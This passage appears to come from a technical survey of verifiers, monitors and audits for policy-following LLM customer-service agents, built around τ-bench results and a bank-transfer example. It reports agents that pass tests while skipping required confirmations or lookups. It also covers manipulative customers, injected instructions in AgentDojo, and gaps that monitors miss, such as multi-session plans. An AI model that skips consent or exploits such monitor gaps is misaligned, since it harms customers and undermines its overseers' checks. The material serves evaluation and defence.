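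Running the automaton takes very little time. ContrAgent takes 0.16 milliseconds per call, and Dang's firewall, which learns its automaton from logs, takes 2.2 milliseconds. Withholding tools can save money because the model processes fewer tool descriptions. With cooperative customers, Sikaroudi's 50 airline tasks cost $1.49 with the gated Haiku agent and $1.70 with the standard one. With gpt-4.1 and impatient customers, the gated agent cost more ($3.47 against $3.13) because its conversations were longer.

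A detector that reads the dialogue also creates more copies of private information. Kang and colleagues point out that a company's rules on privacy, access and retention must also cover the verifier's calls and logs. If an outside company runs the verifier, the bank sends it account details and everything the customer has written.

If the bank kept only the events and deleted the messages, an auditor would know that the labeller recorded a confirmation but could not check whether the customer had said "yes" or "carry on with that then". Keeping transcripts only for flagged sessions has a similar problem, because the violations the detector missed are all in the unflagged sessions. A reasonable compromise is to keep the proposal, the reply and the call for every transfer, plus a small random sample of full sessions for reviewers to read.

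## Measured results: procedure followed, tasks completed, manipulation resisted

Most of the customer service results in the earlier sections come from one family of simulated tests. The first, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has two companies, an airline with 50 tasks and a retailer with 115. A later version, τ²-bench, added the telecoms company.

In each task, a language model plays a customer whose hidden instructions state who she is and what she wants. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. When the conversation ends, software checks that the company's database matches the expected one and that the agent's messages contain any required facts, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

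The instructions leave only one correct outcome, so no human has to judge the conversation. But scoring by outcome also rewards an agent for guessing correctly what the customer wants. Suppose the bank session were a τ-bench task and the customer's hidden instructions were to send 900 pounds today. An agent that made the transfer after "carry on with that then" would produce the expected database and get full marks. It would lose them only if her instructions were just to ask about the fee. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks for returning an order without the customer's confirmation.

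They also introduced a measure of consistency, Pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then:

Pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. If three of four attempts at a task succeed, the task contributes 3/4 to Pass^1, 3/6 to Pass^2 and 0 to Pass^4.

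Two agents that each succeed in 75 percent of their attempts can have very different Pass^4 scores. The score is 0.75 if an agent always completes three tasks out of four and never completes the fourth, but 0 if it fails one of its four attempts at every task. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its Pass^8 was about 25 percent.

Pass^k does not fix the problem with skipped steps, because an agent that omits the confirmation every time can still have a perfect score.

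### PolicyGuide on three companies

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, their verifier for write calls, using GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives Pass^4 in percent.

| Company | Tasks | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retailer | 114 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecoms | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

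The average across the three companies rose from 42 percent without a verifier to 62 percent with PolicyGuide. The telecoms company, whose policy contains most of the strict sequences, accounted for 48 of the 58 tasks gained.

At the retailer, PolicyGuide completed two more tasks than the unguided agent and one more than PolicyGuard, but neither difference is statistically significant. Its lead over PolicyGuard at the airline isn't significant either. The bank's transfer rule is closer to the airline's and retailer's rules than to a telecoms diagnosis, so these results give the bank little reason to prefer PolicyGuide to a check on each write call.

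PolicyGuide was also slightly worse at refusing. It handled 22 of the airline's 24 refusal tasks correctly in every attempt, while PolicyGuard handled all 24. PolicyGuide did better on permitted changes, completing 9 of 26 consistently, compared with PolicyGuard's 5. A bank might reasonably accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for fewer forbidden transfers.

The workflow graph that GPT 5.4 wrote for the airline also worked with other agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, PolicyGuide had a Pass^4 of 68 percent and PolicyGuard had 60 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both had 78 percent.

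### The graph and the verifier

Kang and colleagues also tested the workflow graph and the verifier separately, on the 50 airline tasks and 40 tasks from each of the other companies. The figures are again Pass^4 in percent.

| Version | Airline | Retailer | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph or verifier | 46 | 57.5 | 25 |
| Graph in the agent's instructions, no verifier | 48 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Verifier with the policy text, no graph | 52 | 57.5 | 35 |
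| Verifier with the graph | 62 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

The version in the third row ran its verifier at the same moments as PolicyGuide and gave the agent the same kind of guidance, but it had no graph, so it could not record a position in the workflow. This mattered most in telecoms, where a diagnosis can take many turns and the verifier has to resume at the right step.

Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuide with an existing agent, described in *FlowAgent* (2025), that follows a workflow written in a special language. Software controllers give the agent feedback before each decision and can reject an invalid action afterwards. The researchers translated their telecoms graph into this language and ran FlowAgent on the same 40 tasks. FlowAgent's Pass^4 was 35 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for PolicyGuide.

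This comparison may understate what FlowAgent can do, because the workflow was designed for PolicyGuide. The controllers in this test checked dependencies between tool calls and blocked duplicates. They probably had little influence over the agent's instructions to the customer, which make up much of a telecoms repair.

### Successful runs that broke the procedure

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the telecoms agents had followed the procedure. Two of the researchers independently wrote rules from the company's policy and support manual, then compared their versions and agreed on a final set. The rules cover identification, diagnosis before any fix, consent, the order of the fixes and a final check that the problem is solved. Each system attempted each of the 40 tasks four times, for 160 runs.

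| System | Successful runs | Successful runs that followed every rule | Share of all 160 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph or verifier | 79 | 28 | 17.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 13.1% |
| Graph in the agent's instructions | 78 | 63 | 39.4% |
| Verifier with the policy text | 104 | 68 | 42.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 56.2% |

The agent with PolicyGuard completed more tasks than the unguided agent but followed the whole procedure in fewer runs. This is possible because PolicyGuard intervenes only at write calls, and many of the telecoms company's rules apply to earlier messages and lookups.

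PolicyGuide has the best overall result, mainly because it completed more tasks. Among successful runs, the share that followed every rule was 63 percent with PolicyGuide, 65 percent with the verifier that had only the policy text, and 81 percent with the agent that had the graph in its instructions. These percentages cover different sets of runs, though, and PolicyGuide may have completed harder tasks with more steps to skip.

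PolicyGuide still let the agent break at least one rule in 52 of its 142 successful runs, and the researchers have not established why. The successful runs satisfied 94.5 percent of the checks that applied to them, so an average over individual rules would have made the violations look minor.

Of the published tests described here, this audit is the closest to a conformance check on a conversation, because it checks consent and the order of steps that involve no write call. The researchers wrote the audit's rules for their own system, so an independent audit would be useful.

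### Manipulative customers

Kang and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation with CRAFT, a set of simulated airline customers who make false claims about what they are entitled to. An attack succeeds if the agent makes a forbidden change. The success rate was 0.200 with no verifier, 0.125 with PolicyGuard and 0.087 with PolicyGuide.

Each system faced each of 20 tasks four times, so these rates correspond to 16, 10 and 7 successful attacks out of 80. A difference of three attacks is too small to show that PolicyGuide is safer than PolicyGuard. The attackers did not adapt to the verifier, though a determined fraudster might.

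The test mostly concerns facts, such as whether a ticket qualifies for a refund. PolicyGuide accepts such facts only from tool results, which probably explains why false claims seldom worked. The test provides little evidence about consent, because a customer seeking a forbidden refund will readily confirm it. The bank would need a different test to find out whether its labeller mistakes an ambiguous reply for a yes.

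### Lookups the agent never made

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) examines runs in which the agent reached the right outcome without checking what it needed to know. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says she booked it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The database ends up correct if she is telling the truth.

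To find such cases, the researchers replayed on finished runs the code ToolGuard uses to check write calls. Whenever the code looked something up, they searched the agent's earlier tool results for the same information. If it was missing, they counted a near miss.

Six models were tested on the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Near misses occurred in 8 to 17 percent of the runs that included a write call. In the most common kind of near miss, the agent changed a booking without checking that the new flight was available. The benchmark had no tool for looking up a flight's status, so the researchers added one, but they also accepted the same information from other lookups.

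To test the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7 percent of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 identified the same cases. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17 and 20 percent for the two agents in the sample, because it missed lookups that the agents had made. A company that used the second program without checking a sample by hand would have believed its agent's near-miss rate was more than twice the true figure.

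Near-Miss does not cover rules about confirmation, so it would not flag the bank's unconfirmed transfer. It would flag a transfer made without looking up the customer's limit, if the guard code needed that limit.

Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to individual write calls in successful runs. With no verifier, 47.6 percent of write calls at the retailer lacked a required lookup, compared with 47.3 percent with PolicyGuard and 34.7 percent with PolicyGuide. At the telecoms company, an adapted version of the method found no missing lookups for any of the three systems, but it could not check what the customer had agreed to or the order of steps on her phone. Their audit of the procedure, however, found that most of the unguided agent's successful telecoms runs broke a rule.

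### Auditing the whole conversation

AgentPex, the system described in *Willful Disobedience*, reads the messages. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions, including a list of forbidden transitions between tool calls. Language models then judge whether the agent followed each group of rules. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by three models.

Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. In 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it would worry a bank much less than an unconfirmed transfer would.

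An overall score can also hide the most important violations. Of the three models, o4-mini had the best average score for following the required order of steps, but it was the only one that skipped a required identity check, and it did so seven times.

The researchers checked 13 of AgentPex's reported violations by hand and found no false alarms. They checked only two of the runs it judged compliant, so the sample shows little about how many violations AgentPex misses. They also had each run judged only once, and a language model may give a different verdict the second time.

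*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a much lower rate. A language model judged that 9.7 percent of τ²-bench runs without the paper's safeguard contained a tool call that broke the policy. Once added, the safeguard stopped 411 out-of-order calls, mostly because the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the relevant record.

These audits all used versions of τ²-bench, but they counted different things:

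| Audit | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Willful Disobedience*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Any violation of the extracted rules | 83% of runs with full marks |
| Kang and colleagues, unguided telecoms agent | Any violation of the researchers' procedural rules | 65% of successful runs |
| Rabinovich and colleagues, six airline agents | A write call without a required lookup | 8–17% of runs with a write call |
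| *LEANGUARD*, unguarded agents | A tool call that broke the policy | 9.7% of runs |

A company that wants to know how often its agent skips steps therefore has to decide which steps matter. For the bank, the most useful figure would be the share of transfers made without a valid confirmation, which none of these audits reports separately.

### Compliance scores for tool calls

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to score an agent's tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the weight of the rules the agent followed divided by the total weight. If the rules have a total weight of 40 and the agent breaks one with a weight of 2, it scores 0.95. As with fitness scores, the bank would have to check separately whether the broken rule was the one requiring confirmation.

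The same rules can also block calls while the agent works. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of blocking calls on seven models, using 12 artificial workflows. The first blocked a violating call with a warning but allowed the agent to repeat it. This raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the models rarely repeated a blocked call. The second ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and it produced the worst results for four models because they had no chance to recover.

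This is encouraging for PolicyGuide, whose gate also lets a repeated call through. But the tools in these workflows only did arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`. An agent has less reason to repeat a blocked call with them than when an impatient customer tells it to "just do it".

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward for training a small model. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on workflow patterns it had not seen in training. A bank could train its agent this way and still run the detector to catch remaining violations. The score covers only tool calls, so it would not teach the agent to recognise a customer's confirmation unless something else recorded that confirmation as an event.

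### Traces in which nobody can approve anything

The lack of recorded confirmations caused more trouble in a study of attacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested MonPoly, an existing monitor, on recordings from two security benchmarks. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads, and STAC contains chains of ordinary-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment or deletion.

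The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 percent of the STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3 percent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, which would make them useless for blocking payments.

Every recorded AgentDojo run contains a single user message, which sets the task. The user never gets a turn to approve a payment, so a rule that requires approval flags every payment, harmless or not. STAC has several user turns, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

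A more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data, worked better than requiring approval. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut alarms in harmless runs from 44 to 24 percent, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because this comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the recorded models, the same change removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs. The study also found that the monitor should trust account data only when it came from a lookup the agent had made.

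The researchers then searched 1,980 τ-bench recordings for approvals. In 52.5 percent, the customer replied to the agent with explicit permission before a write call. Conversations can therefore provide the events that the bank's rule needs, but these recordings contain no labelled attacks.

### A test for the whole detector

According to the study, the best addition would be a dataset that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels. *TACT-Bench* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing tool-using agents against users who adapt their approach during a conversation. Its test data include lists of forbidden actions, which are hidden from the safeguards being tested. One safeguard checks tool calls without access to the dialogue, and the researchers identified two cases in which the violation exists only in the dialogue.

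To test the bank's detector, researchers would need labels that show which transitions the policy forbids at each point. A list of forbidden actions is not quite enough, because a transfer is forbidden only until the customer confirms it. The labels should also record the customer's sub-goals and which proposal each "yes" answers. Researchers could then tell whether a wrong verdict came from an error in inferring her goal, in recognizing her consent or in the automaton.

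The dataset should pair each violation with a compliant conversation that ends in the same action, as Cong and colleagues did for office workflows. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging every transfer.

It would also need customers who behave like real ones. Language models play the customers in all the τ-bench results, and small changes to the models' instructions can have a large effect, as Sikaroudi showed with impatient customers.

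The evidence also comes from very few companies. Sikaroudi, Kang and colleagues, and Rabinovich and colleagues all used the same simulated airline, so their results do not independently confirm that the methods work elsewhere. In most cases the researchers were testing their own systems. A bank could learn more from a trial on its own past sessions, with reviewers who do not know the detector's verdicts.

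### Harm that follows the procedure

A session can follow every step and still cause harm that even a perfect conformance check would miss. For example, someone may have deceived a customer about who will receive her money. If she passes the identity check, reads the recipient and amount, and clearly confirms the payment, the verdict is still "satisfied". The bank needs separate fraud checks for these payments, such as comparing the recipient's name with the name on the account and holding unusual payments for review. Asking her to confirm again would not help much if she still believes what she was told.

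A harmful plan can also extend over several sessions, each of which complies with the policy. The detector starts a new trace for each session, so it cannot detect a pattern across them. Kurady and colleagues point out that a workflow can violate a policy even when it passes every individual check and no component fails. The bank therefore needs limits and fraud monitoring that apply to the customer and the account across sessions.

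In other cases, the violation depends on facts that neither the agent nor the detector can access. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break an organisation's policy because of facts such as who the recipient is or where a document came from. At the bank, another department might have restricted payments to an account and recorded this only where the agent has no access. The complementary safeguard is a check at the point of payment with access to such records.

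Finally, the policy may have a gap. Suppose the bank gives its agent a new tool for raising transfer limits, and nobody writes a rule for it. If the automaton ignores events it has no rules for, the agent can use the tool without causing a violation. The bank can prevent this by blocking every write tool that the policy does not cover. A rule that permits too much is harder to find, because the detector marks sessions that rely on it as compliant. The policy's owner has to look for such rules by reviewing complaints, losses and a sample of the sessions that passed.
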